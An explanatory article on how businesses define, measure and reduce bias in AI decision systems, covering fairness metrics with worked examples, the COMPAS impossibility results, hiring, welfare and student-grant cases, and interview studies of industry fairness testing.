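# How businesses understand, remove and measure bias in the AI systems they deploy

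## What bias in an AI system means and how it is counted

An AI system is biased when it systematically treats groups of people differently in a way that calls for justification. Bias has become a practical concern for businesses because they now use software to make, or help make, many decisions about people, such as whom to interview, what price to show and who gets a loan. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank job applicants.

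Most of these systems learn from examples. A developer collects past cases with recorded outcomes, a program searches them for patterns that go with the outcome, and the resulting model applies those patterns to new people. The model can pass over women or older workers more often even if nobody wrote a rule against them. The law in many countries forbids discrimination on protected characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. A company that wants to know whether its model disadvantages any of these groups has to count its results by group, though it isn't obvious exactly what to count.

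### Three senses of one word

Engineers, statisticians and lawyers use "bias" to mean different things, so a company can ask its vendor (the firm that builds and sells the system) about one kind of bias and get a truthful answer about another. Emory and Grossman (2026) distinguish these meanings for judges and attorneys in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*.

An engineer may mean a model's learned tendency. Autocorrect leans towards "the" and away from "teh"; a navigation system leans towards certain routes. Without such leanings a model would produce random output, so in this sense an unbiased model is a useless one. (Engineers also use "bias" for a purely mathematical setting inside a model, which adds to the muddle.)

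In statistics, bias means systematic error, where outputs consistently miss the truth in the same direction. Such errors need not involve groups of people. Badly calibrated factory sensors can skew a maintenance model's predictions, and a shop's demand forecast becomes less accurate as its customers age.

Lawyers use "bias" to mean an unjustified difference between groups, which is what regulators, courts and rejected applicants care about. Emory and Grossman use two dice to distinguish this from a mere tendency. A gambler secretly plays with a die weighted to land on six. A school class builds an identical die after its teacher promises better grades for sixes rolled by any means. Both dice have the same tendency, but only the gambler cheats anyone. So nobody can tell whether a system is biased in this sense by inspecting the model alone. The answer also depends on the deployer, the organisation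 that uses the system to make decisions, and on what it does with the results.

The senses overlap, and Emory and Grossman claim that all discriminatory bias is also statistical bias. That holds only if "statistical bias" includes the neglect of useful information. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a bank that estimates the risk of default from an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. If white and minority applicants default equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are right on average for both groups, so that one in ten people with an estimated risk of 10% defaults, whatever their group. Yet the bank turns away creditworthy minority applicants who happen to live in high-risk areas, and it could have chosen its method in order to do so. The practice is closely related to redlining, which is illegal.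 A vendor's assurance that its scores are accurate for every group, even if true, therefore does not show that the system is free of discriminatory bias.

### One hiring model, step by step

Bias can enter at any point between a company's past decisions and its next one. One unusually well-documented example is pymetrics, a vendor that screened job applicants with short online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records for December 2018 to December 2022, covering about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, and describe how pymetrics built its models.

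For each model, the employer named at least 50 people who currently held the job, and pymetrics used them as its examples of success. Who was in that group depended on whom the employer had hired and who had stayed. An employer that had seldom hired Black applicants had few Black employees to name, and one whose female staff soon left had few women. The framing of the task also mattered, because looking for people who resemble current staff is different from looking for people who can do the work.

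The label, which is the recorded outcome a model learns to predict, came next. The employer wanted to know who would do the job well, but the model learned to predict who played the games like the chosen employees and unlike a random draw of profiles from the pymetrics database. The examples of success could not include good applicants whom the employer had once turned away.

When people assign labels by judgement, their habits also affect the labels. Emory and Grossman mention junior lawyers who review batches of almost entirely irrelevant documents and still mark some as relevant, because finding none would feel like not doing the job. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes this problem in a model that selected welfare applications for closer investigation. The city took the model's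 "investigation-worthy" labels from past investigations and admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

A model's inputs are called features. Pymetrics' features came from 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism, and did not include race or sex. A protected characteristic can still influence a model that leaves it out, because any feature that correlates with it can serve as a proxy, as a postcode does for race in a segregated city. Amsterdam's designers knew this, and tested their results by group even though none of their 15 features named an applicant's sex or ethnic background.

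Leaving a characteristic out of a model can even create bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of violent crime. Women are usually less likely to reoffend violently than men with similar criminal records, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates the danger from women.

The pymetrics model computed a score between 0 and 1 from the features. Scores go wrong when the examples used to train a model differ from the people it now scores. If few of the examples came from a group, the model had little data for learning what success looks like in that group. Amsterdam's examples were unrepresentative in a simpler way, because more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

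In the standard set-up, pymetrics recommended only applicants who scored above 0.5. Where one group's scores run slightly lower on average, the choice of cut-off determines how much that gap matters. A lenient cut-off lets most of both groups through, but a strict one, near the top of the range, can turn a small gap in scores into a large gap in who gets an interview.

Recruiters formally made the final decision. The average position drew 2,404 applications, and the models advised against 41.8% of all applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat that advice as equivalent to rejection, since nobody could have reviewed that many applications by hand. Some employers split the recommended applicants into two tiers, while others sorted all applicants into five, so identical scores could have different consequences at different firms. A recruiter who makes exceptions for only some candidates adds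 a further difference that is not in the model.

### The measures, and a worked example

A company can calculate some measures of bias just by knowing how many people are in each group and how many of them the system selected, but other measures also require knowing who deserved to be selected.

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 job applicants, of whom 500 in A and 200 in B are suitable. The base rate, the share of a group that actually has the outcome the model predicts, is therefore 50% in A and 20% in B. The model selects 80% of the suitable applicants in each group, and 80% of the applicants it selects from each group are suitable. By these two measures, it treats the groups equally.

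| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | suitable ÷ all applicants | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |
| True positive rate | suitable and selected ÷ all suitable | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| Precision | suitable and selected ÷ all selected | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | unsuitable but selected ÷ all unsuitable | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |
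| Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |
| Impact ratio | selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The impact ratio is the measure best known to American employers, because of the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, has kept this rule of thumb in its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures since 1978. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, a difference in selection rates large enough to call for scrutiny. A smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it comes from only a few applicants or if a special recruiting drive has made the applicant pool atypical. The model in the example, with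 a thousand applicants in each group, has an impact ratio of 0.4, far below the threshold.

The false positive rates also differ fourfold. The model selects 20% of unsuitable applicants in group A and 5% of those in group B. Who is harmed by a false positive depends on the decision. In hiring, it benefits the applicant and harms the employer, while in a fraud check it puts an honest person under investigation. Hiring can harm suitable applicants by overlooking them, and here the model rejects 20% of the suitable applicants in each group.

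How can a model with equal true positive rates and equal precision produce such unequal results? The measures hang together through an identity, in which p stands for the base rate:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

If p is the share of a group who are suitable, the suitable people the model selects make up p × true positive rate of the group. For each of them, it also selects (1 − precision) / precision unsuitable people, or one for every four at a precision of 80%. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly selected as a share of the group, and dividing by 1 − p, the share who are unsuitable, gives the false positive rate. With p / (1 − p) as the first factor, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for B.

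The selection rate equals p × true positive rate / precision, where p is the base rate. When two groups have the same true positive rate and the same precision, these terms cancel out and the impact ratio equals the ratio of the base rates, 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, even without hostile intent or a faulty feature.

### What no model can achieve

The identity became important through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were correct equally often for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings were correct and that, given the data, Northpointe's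 finding led to ProPublica's.

Her result follows from the identity. If two groups have different base rates and a tool has the same precision in both, its false positive rate and true positive rate cannot both be equal across the groups. The exception is a tool with 100% precision, which wrongly selects nobody (leaving aside a tool that finds no true cases). In the records she used of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended within two years. If precision and true positive rates were equal across the two groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

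Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores, before anyone has applied a cut-off. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% have the predicted outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
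- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold at once only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Calibration requires a group's average score to equal its base rate, p. That average also equals p × h + (1 − p) × l, where h is the average score of people with the outcome and l is the average score of people without it. The other two conditions require h and l to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation p = p × h + (1 − p) × l can hold for both only when h is 1 and l is 0, which means that the score predicts every outcome correctly.

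Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The same constraint applies to scores given by a panel of human judges, because nothing in the proof depends on a computer.

At least one measure therefore has to differ between the groups, and Chouldechova lists the choices. In the worked example, an employer can keep precision and true positive rates equal and accept false positive rates of 20% for A and 5% for B. Or it can insist on equal precision and equal false positive rates. The model would then have to bring A's false positive rate down to 5%, which by the identity means finding only 20% of A's suitable applicants. A's selection rate would fall to 12.5%, and A, rather than B, would fall below the four-fifths line. (Raising B's false positive rate to 20% instead is impossible,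 since the model would need to find 320% of B's suitable applicants.) The third choice is to equalise both error rates and let precision differ. If the model selected 20% of the unsuitable people in B as well, it would choose 320 people there, only half of them suitable, and the impact ratio would rise to 0.64, which is still too low. To reach 0.8 without selecting fewer people from A, it would have to select 400 from B, where only 200 are suitable.

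These sacrifices are large because the base rates in the example are far apart. The gap was smaller in the Broward County data, but Chouldechova estimated that matching the false positive rates at equal precision would still have required the tool to give a low-risk rating to about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

The Amsterdam welfare model shows what the conflict looks like to people who must approve a system. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the city's first version:

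| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged for investigation | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures, but on the last, 1 minus precision, it disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because its flags on them were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, reasoning that an investigation without cause does harm and that groups should bear this burden evenly. That choice is defensible, but it rests on values, and a different choice would have led to a different verdict on the same model.

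The conflict arises from a difference between the two groups that can be calculated from these percentages. About 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. Much of the argument about bias depends on whether this difference reflects the applicants themselves or the caseworkers who judged them.

### When a difference is discrimination

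An employer accused of discrimination based on the worked example could argue that suitable applicants had the same chance of being selected in both groups, and that selected applicants were equally likely to be suitable. The model selected fewer people from B because fewer of them were suitable. On this view, the impact ratio of 0.4 reflects a difference between the applicants rather than discrimination.

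Corbett-Davies and Goel put the defence in statistical terms. They argue that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on how the decision-maker treats people, so an accurate model should produce unequal error rates when the spread differs between groups. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Equalising the rates often means treating some low-risk members of one group as high-risk and some high-risk members of another as low-risk, which can hurt people in every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel would usually prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected characteristics where these improve the estimate, and then apply the same threshold to everyone.

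American law does not treat every gap between groups as unlawful. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case behind the doctrine of disparate impact, the Supreme Court rejected a high-school diploma requirement that shut out most Black employees, because the diploma had little to do with job performance. The same gap would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the work. The EEOC guidelines likewise treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has shown that it is valid for the job.

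The current US administration wants a much narrower rule. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, calls the guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. The EEOC plans to withdraw them. The law firm Ogletree Deakins gives January 2027 as the projected date, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

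The defence is arithmetically sound, but it assumes that the company knows who is suitable. Nobody observes suitability directly. A company has records of whom it hired, whom it promoted and how managers rated them, and if managers discriminated, the base rates in those records reflect that discrimination. Suppose that 400 of the applicants in B would do the job well, but the company's way of judging people recognises only half of them. The model still selects 200 people from B. Even if all 200 are good, it has found at most 50% of B's suitable applicants, against 80% in A. The company's own table would still show 80% for both groups. If the model had treated the groups alike, with true base rates of 50% and 40%, the impact ratio would have been 0.8.

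Corbett-Davies and Goel concede this problem, which they call label bias. Black and white people are arrested and convicted at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model that predicts arrests overstates the risk from Black defendants. They see no easy solution, but advise predicting outcomes that are harder to distort, such as arrests for violent crime. Chouldechova gives a similar caution about her own data. In the statistics she cites, American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants recorded as law-abiding probably did reoffend. If police catch one group more readily than another, every error rate in the dispute over COMPAS is unreliable.

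Comparing similar people only partly settles whether a system is biased. Among defendants with no recorded reoffence, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.72, so some of the gap reflects differences that a court might accept as relevant. But the number of prior offences comes from police records, and adjusting for it assumes that those records are fair.

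True positive rate, false positive rate and precision give more information about a system than the impact ratio does, but all three depend on the label. The selection rate and the impact ratio require only a count of who applied and who got through, so they can reveal a gap that a biased label would hide. This makes them useful as a first check, but they cannot show whether a gap is justified.

To reach the verdict, a company needs a different kind of evidence. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, the former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows (2026) says the question to ask of any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The guidelines allow several kinds of evidence, including data showing that scores predict important elements of job performance, or proof that the test is representative of the work itself. Under the guidelines,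 an employer with two equally valid procedures should also use the one with less adverse impact. Measuring performance by managers' ratings reintroduces the label problem, so a sample of the actual work is often safer evidence. The evidence for the pymetrics games is disputed. Earlier critics doubted that game scores can predict success in a job, and Bommasani and colleagues, who had millions of scores, did not test whether they do.

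## What companies understand and do about bias

Before a company can judge whether its own system is biased, someone has to count the results by group, choose a suitable measure and be able to act on the answer. Most people who build AI in industry now know that bias is a problem, and more of their employers test for it than around 2020. But when researchers ask these practitioners how they test, many describe checks that would miss bias, and others have none.

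*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. The industry uses "responsible AI" for work on bias, privacy, transparency, safety and similar concerns, so only part of the review deals with bias. Practitioners usually discuss bias under the name "fairness", and they call the search for it "fairness testing".

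### The case that companies have improved

Deng and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed research published between 2018 and August 2025, and kept only studies in which researchers questioned or observed people in industry. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants, while 28 studies used surveys and 26 used workshops. Researchers observed people at work in their usual setting in only three studies, and ran controlled experiments in two. The evidence is therefore almost entirely what practitioners say about their own work, and people who volunteer for an interview about ethics probably care more about it than their colleagues do.

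The sample is also heavily Western. By the review's main count, 130 of the 161 studies included participants from the United States, 62 included some from the UK or Europe, and nine included some from Asia. A later passage, however, puts the American share at only 38%. Researchers mostly spoke to machine-learning engineers, responsible-AI specialists and designers, and seldom to lawyers, executives or the staff who buy software. This is a serious gap, because a retailer that buys its hiring software may not employ any machine-learning engineers. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing, though their findings are unflattering to the industry.

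In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and some believed that their work raised no such issues. They worried more about privacy, because data protection law had forced them to think about it. More recent interviewees can usually explain why fairness matters. Most of this evidence compares different groups of people, who may differ in other ways too. The researcher Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Yet in four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, privacy came top every time, while fairness ranked high in two and lower in the others.

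Testing has changed as well. In the earlier studies, developers found bias by chance, raised it informally with colleagues or reacted after outsiders complained. Employers told some of them to deal with public calamities rather than look for harmful bias. Since 2023, researchers have found more companies with set procedures. Smith and colleagues interviewed fairness specialists who had built their own testing pipelines, and Voria and colleagues found that testing had become a habit for some developers whose employers supported it. Several studies from 2024 and 2025 describe teams that consider possible harm to marginalised groups while still deciding what a model should do.

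Practitioners also have better tools. Fairness toolkits, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, are free software packages that calculate measures of bias. Few practitioners knew about them before 2022, but many now use them and adapt them to their own products. A few companies count good documentation of a model's evaluation towards employees' performance targets.

Despite this progress, studies from 2024 and 2025 still report that even people assigned to responsible-AI work often lack the expertise or training for it, and that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. These are the two most common complaints in the literature, and each appears in more than 120 of the 161 studies. The counts cover every year and every branch of responsible AI, so they don't show how common either problem is today in work on bias.

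Even in finance, healthcare and human resources, where discrimination law already applies, the few studies found that companies rarely assigned fairness testing to anyone who knew how to do it, though they tended to make it a formal requirement.

### How many practitioners measure bias

Two interview studies from 2025 describe in more detail what testing involves. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people whose AI projects spanned 23 countries. Their recruitment messages asked for experience with AI and did not mention fairness, which kept people especially interested in fairness from dominating the sample.

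Asked how they checked fairness, 11 of the 26 participants said they relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. Three used explicit fairness measures, such as comparing selection rates or error rates between groups, and 12 had no evaluation or an improvised one. A separate table in the paper gives these figures as 16, two and eight, and the difference is not explained. By either count, at most three participants explicitly measured bias.

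These numbers are not a reliable estimate for all companies. Several of the participants are researchers, one of them a professor, and many work on computer vision or telecommunications. A few work in finance, and none is listed as working on hiring. The interviews may also overstate what participants knew at the start, because the interviewers explained fairness to anyone unfamiliar with it. One participant, who said he was hearing of the idea for the first time, gave a reasonable definition later in the interview.

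For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people at a single South American software company with 1,200 employees. The interviewees worked on four projects: a sign-language translator, a facial recognition system, predictive models for the energy industry and a language-model application for education. Some of their testing was sensible. One participant described bringing in people with different skin tones to see how the algorithm responded to each, and another helped build a database that reflected Brazil's ethnic diversity.

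But the teams had no formal guidelines and made up their methods as they went. Data scientists and programmers, often the people who had built the model, did most of the checking, while the company's professional testers played only a small part. Several participants admitted they had not thoroughly tested what would happen if the incoming data changed sharply, as it can after a system goes into use.

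The interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes, and a language model did the first round of sorting the answers, which the researchers then checked by hand. The two studies also share an author, Ronnie de Souza Santos, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams.

Much of the difference between these findings and the reports of established testing pipelines probably comes from whom the researchers asked. Smith and colleagues sought out fairness specialists, who tend to work at companies that have created such jobs. Boufaied and colleagues accepted anyone with practical AI experience, and most of their participants worked in teams of four to twelve people. A small team building a model for a telecoms client may not have changed at all, even though large technology companies with dedicated staff have improved a great deal.

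Even a skilled practitioner can be overruled on fairness. The most thorough participant in one study, a data science manager in North America, broke down results by gender, age and region and calculated several fairness measures with Fairlearn. But the manager said fairness would lose out to other priorities unless somebody had explicitly made it a product requirement.

### Common mistakes

The simplest mistake is to delete sensitive attributes from the data. Deng and colleagues' review describes a 2022 study, also led by Deng, in which practitioners who saw sex as a sensitive feature tried to reduce bias by removing or ignoring it. An engineer told Boufaied and colleagues that they had removed gender and city from a model and found it fairer, and a data scientist said they had agreed with the finance department to exclude "special abilities", apparently a reference to disability.

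Deleting the gender column often fails to remove bias because other data act as proxies for gender. The engineer may have been right about that model, but the only way to check is to compare its results for men and women, which a company can no longer do once it has erased gender from its records.

Toolkits also make fairness measures easier to misuse, because they can calculate a dozen in seconds. In a 2023 study by Balayn and coauthors, many practitioners ran all the measures without understanding what they meant, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. An analyst can nearly always find measures that support this argument. In the worked example, a report giving only the hiring model's true positive rates and precision would be accurate, but it would hide the fact that the model selected applicants from group A at two and a half times the rate of those from group B.

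Fairness measures conflict whenever base rates differ between groups, so a company that calculates enough of them will usually find a reassuring result. It can guard against this by choosing the measure that matters for the decision, and writing down why, before anyone sees the results.

Not everyone who does this means to deceive. In interview studies from 2021 to 2025, people who wanted to use toolkits often could not tell "disparate impact" from "equal opportunity", so they had no good reason to prefer either. In a toolkit, "disparate impact" refers to a comparison of selection rates rather than to the legal doctrine, and "equal opportunity" refers to a comparison of true positive rates.

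Selective reporting can also affect the choice of test cases. A participant in the study by Boufaied and colleagues described rephrasing questions to a chatbot many times and picking the versions where it reacted least to sensitive attributes. That may be a good way to choose wording for the finished product, but testing the chatbot with only those questions would hide its bias.

Some practitioners treat an accurate model as a fair one. One participant, discussing a Covid-19 dataset, said the model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. At the South American company, a participant told de Souza Santos and colleagues that the team used accuracy, recall and precision to make sure there were no apparent biases. Recall (also called the true positive rate) and precision can reveal a difference between groups only if the team calculates them separately for each group.

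Accuracy can mislead even when a team measures it separately for each group. In the worked example, the model selects 400 suitable people and rejects 400 unsuitable ones in group A, so it classifies 800 of the 1,000 applicants correctly. In group B it selects 160 suitable people and rejects 760 unsuitable ones, so it classifies 920 correctly.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
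| Correct decisions | 800 of 1,000 | 920 of 1,000 | 1,720 of 2,000 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 92% | 86% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 35% |

The model passes the 80% test and looks better for B than for A, although it selects a much smaller share of B. This is because most people in B are labelled unsuitable, so rejecting them usually counts as correct. A model that rejected every applicant in B would still be correct for 800 of them, and so as accurate for B as for A.

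The last of these mistakes contains a good deal of truth, because data often are the problem. Twelve of the 26 participants in the study by Boufaied and colleagues defined fairness in terms of data quality. An engineer in Ecuador found that a model trained on American images kept making errors with Black people there, and the company set up its own team to create and label data. More suitable images are an obvious way to fix such errors.

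They don't address bias from other sources, such as the cut-off score pymetrics used or its choice of current employees as the standard of success. A team could collect perfectly representative data without changing either.

A concern for "balanced data" can also be about bias in the statistical sense and have little to do with groups of people. One participant worried that a medical dataset contained more patients than healthy subjects. Another wrote a fairness requirement that a model should predict traffic consistently on all types of road. Both are reasonable engineering concerns, but a team can address them fully without comparing women with men or older people with younger ones.

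The toolkits have the opposite weakness. Practitioners told Deng and colleagues that the toolkits mostly evaluate a model's predictions and help little with earlier work such as exploring the data and choosing features. The reviewers also found a lack of tools for checking how people label data. A careful team might balance its data and run the full toolkit without asking whether it had chosen the right outcome to predict.

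### Why the work loses out

Better training would prevent some of these mistakes, but people who know what to do often lack the time or authority to do it. When Boufaied and colleagues asked how teams weighed fairness against performance, usability and deadlines, 16 of the 26 participants left fairness out of the decision. Six treated it as negotiable, and four as a core value. When asked about missing product features, one researcher called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another participant would deliver on time but tell the supervisor or customer that some fairness issues remained.

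Deadlines especially limit work on bias, because customers notice a missing feature at once, while a gap between groups goes unseen until someone measures it. Some participants told De Souza Santos and colleagues that pressure for quick results had kept them from investigating bias in depth. Deng and colleagues describe the same pattern in other companies, where the product team sets the timetable and budget, and whoever checks for bias has to fit in a superficial evaluation before the launch. Managers often resist requests for more thorough checks if these would cost money or cause a delay.

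Small companies find it harder to address bias than large ones do. In a 2021 study by Crockett and coauthors, people at startups and other small businesses recognised that they should check their models for bias, but had little capacity to do so while they were struggling to survive. Large companies can afford dedicated teams, but these are often badly understaffed, and practitioners commonly blame the staff shortage for burnout.

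In many companies it is also unclear who is responsible for fairness. Ten of the 26 participants in the study by Boufaied and colleagues said that their organisation had no official record of its fairness requirements, and some passed them on by word of mouth in meetings. Only four mentioned managers or other leaders among those who interpreted the requirements. The researchers found no meaningful differences by role, seniority or region, and concluded that the weakness is industry-wide. A sample of 26 is too small to establish that, since it could miss even a large difference between regions.

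Even when a company employs both technical and legal staff, they may not understand each other. Suppose a lawyer asks whether a hiring model has adverse impact, and a data scientist replies that it satisfies equal opportunity. Neither may notice that these are different measures. The model in the worked example satisfies equal opportunity but still has adverse impact.

The studies in the review describe many similar failures. Engineers and data scientists had no training in explaining fairness audit results to managers or compliance staff. People with a background in law, ethics or design struggled to turn policies into instructions that engineers could follow. Some researchers have tried to address this by designing tools with both groups. Bogucka and coauthors, for example, developed an impact assessment form with AI developers and compliance specialists, who found it practical and suited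 to the EU's AI Act. Such work is still uncommon. Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed a tool made for a particular application, industry or stage of development.

A company might also avoid measuring bias for fear of what it would find, since a rejected applicant's lawyer could try to obtain a table of selection rates by group. This motive is plausible, but Deng and colleagues do not list it among the obstacles practitioners describe. That does not rule it out, because the people most likely to have this fear are in-house lawyers and executives, whom researchers have seldom interviewed.

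Practitioners more often describe the law as a help. They use the risk of breaking a regulation to get money and staff from managers whom ethical arguments would not persuade, and even the prospect of new rules has led companies to create policies and jobs. By the same logic, if the EEOC withdraws its guidelines on employee selection as planned, American staff who want to test for adverse impact would lose an argument for doing so.

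Legal pressure can also lead companies to produce paperwork instead of changing their practices. The reviewers cite earlier research by Edelman on how personnel departments responded to antidiscrimination law. Companies set up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of diligence, even where their practices stayed the same. Some practitioners already fear that their fairness work is turning into a box-ticking exercise.

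### What business leaders report

Surveys of business leaders look more encouraging at first. The main one appears in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The AI Index team and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed leaders in several regions and industries in 2024 and 2025, but not in China.

| Share of respondents who said that | 2024 | 2025 |
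|---|---|---|
| their organisation had no responsible-AI policies | 24% | 11% |
| no business function was mainly responsible for AI governance | 9% | 5% |
| gaps in knowledge and training were a main obstacle | 51% | 59% |
| limited resources or budget were a main obstacle | 45% | 48% |
| uncertainty about regulation was a main obstacle | 40% | 41% |
| equity and fairness were a relevant risk | 34% | 30% |
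| their organisation was actively reducing that risk | 29% | 22% |

The share of companies without a responsible-AI policy more than halved in a year. But the share working to reduce risks to fairness fell by seven percentage points, while the share working to reduce inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Companies can evidently have a responsible-AI policy without working on bias, and many may have written theirs to address wrong answers and security breaches. The increase in reported knowledge gaps is harder to interpret, but it could be a good sign, since people often discover how little they know only when they start the work.

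More companies can now name someone in charge, but that person may know little about discrimination. Information security was the most common home for AI governance, at 21% of organisations, followed by risk and compliance at 19%. Legal departments had the job in 6%. Dedicated AI governance roles had it in 17%, up from 14% the year before. (The chapter's own highlights turn this into a claim that such roles "grew 17%".)

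Only 14% of the business leaders surveyed named a lack of executive support as a main obstacle. This is hard to reconcile with the more than 120 studies in which practitioners described responsible AI as a low priority. The two findings come from different questions put to different people, but business leaders are not the best judges of whether they give enough support.

The survey also calls for caution because McKinsey advises companies on AI, and so benefits from findings that companies have a long way to go and that policies pay off. Respondents rated their organisations at an average of 2.3 on a four-point scale of maturity, and 36% said that responsible-AI policies had improved their operations. Another limitation is that nobody compared those organisations with similar ones that had no policy.

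*Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, which covers an earlier round, explains that McKinsey scored the answers of more than 750 leaders in 38 countries on its own scale, the AI Trust Maturity Model. For the latest round, a summary by a software vendor, CBOT's *The New Priority of the Agentic Age*, puts the sample at about 500 organisations and describes the respondents as executives responsible for AI governance and risk. If that is right, the survey largely missed companies where nobody has that responsibility, and the executives who did respond were rating their own work. A change in who answered could also explain some of the differences between the two years, including the fall in attention to fairness.

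The figures are still a fair guide to what executives believe about their companies, and the spread of policies fits the formal procedures that academic researchers have found since 2023. But Stanford HAI gives no figure for how many of these companies had ever compared their systems' results for different groups of people.

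## Removing bias from training data

A company that finds a gap between groups in a model's results can try to close it by changing the training data, the training process, or the finished model's scores. Engineers call all of these changes debiasing. Each method addresses only some sources of bias, so it helps to know what caused the gap before choosing one, but often nobody does. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on the science of AI training, describes current practice as trial and error in which practitioners measure bias after training and then try a remedy, because they have no theory to predict which change to the data would produce the result they want.

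### Deleting the sensitive column

Deleting race or sex from the training data stops a model from treating two people differently when the rest of their data is identical, but the model can still use proxies, which are other variables that correlate with race or sex.

A Dutch case shows that even a simple rule can contain proxies for origin. Between 2012 and 2023 DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, scored students on the risk that they were falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The rule used three inputs, which were type of education, age and distance to the parents' address, and did not use origin. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher.

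In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into clusters by these three inputs and estimated from national statistics how many in each cluster had a non-European migration background.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high-risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, typically living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
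| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The table implies that even if a student's background had made no difference to the rating within each cluster, the rule would still have rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high-risk, and about 18% of the others. This gap would arise because the groups are spread unevenly across the clusters.

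A gap like this could be justified if the three inputs predicted misuse. DUO had manually reviewed only 3,179 of the students in the data, too few for Holstege and colleagues to base their audit on actual outcomes. They also note that the rule lacked justification from the start. The practice went unnoticed for over ten years and affected more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

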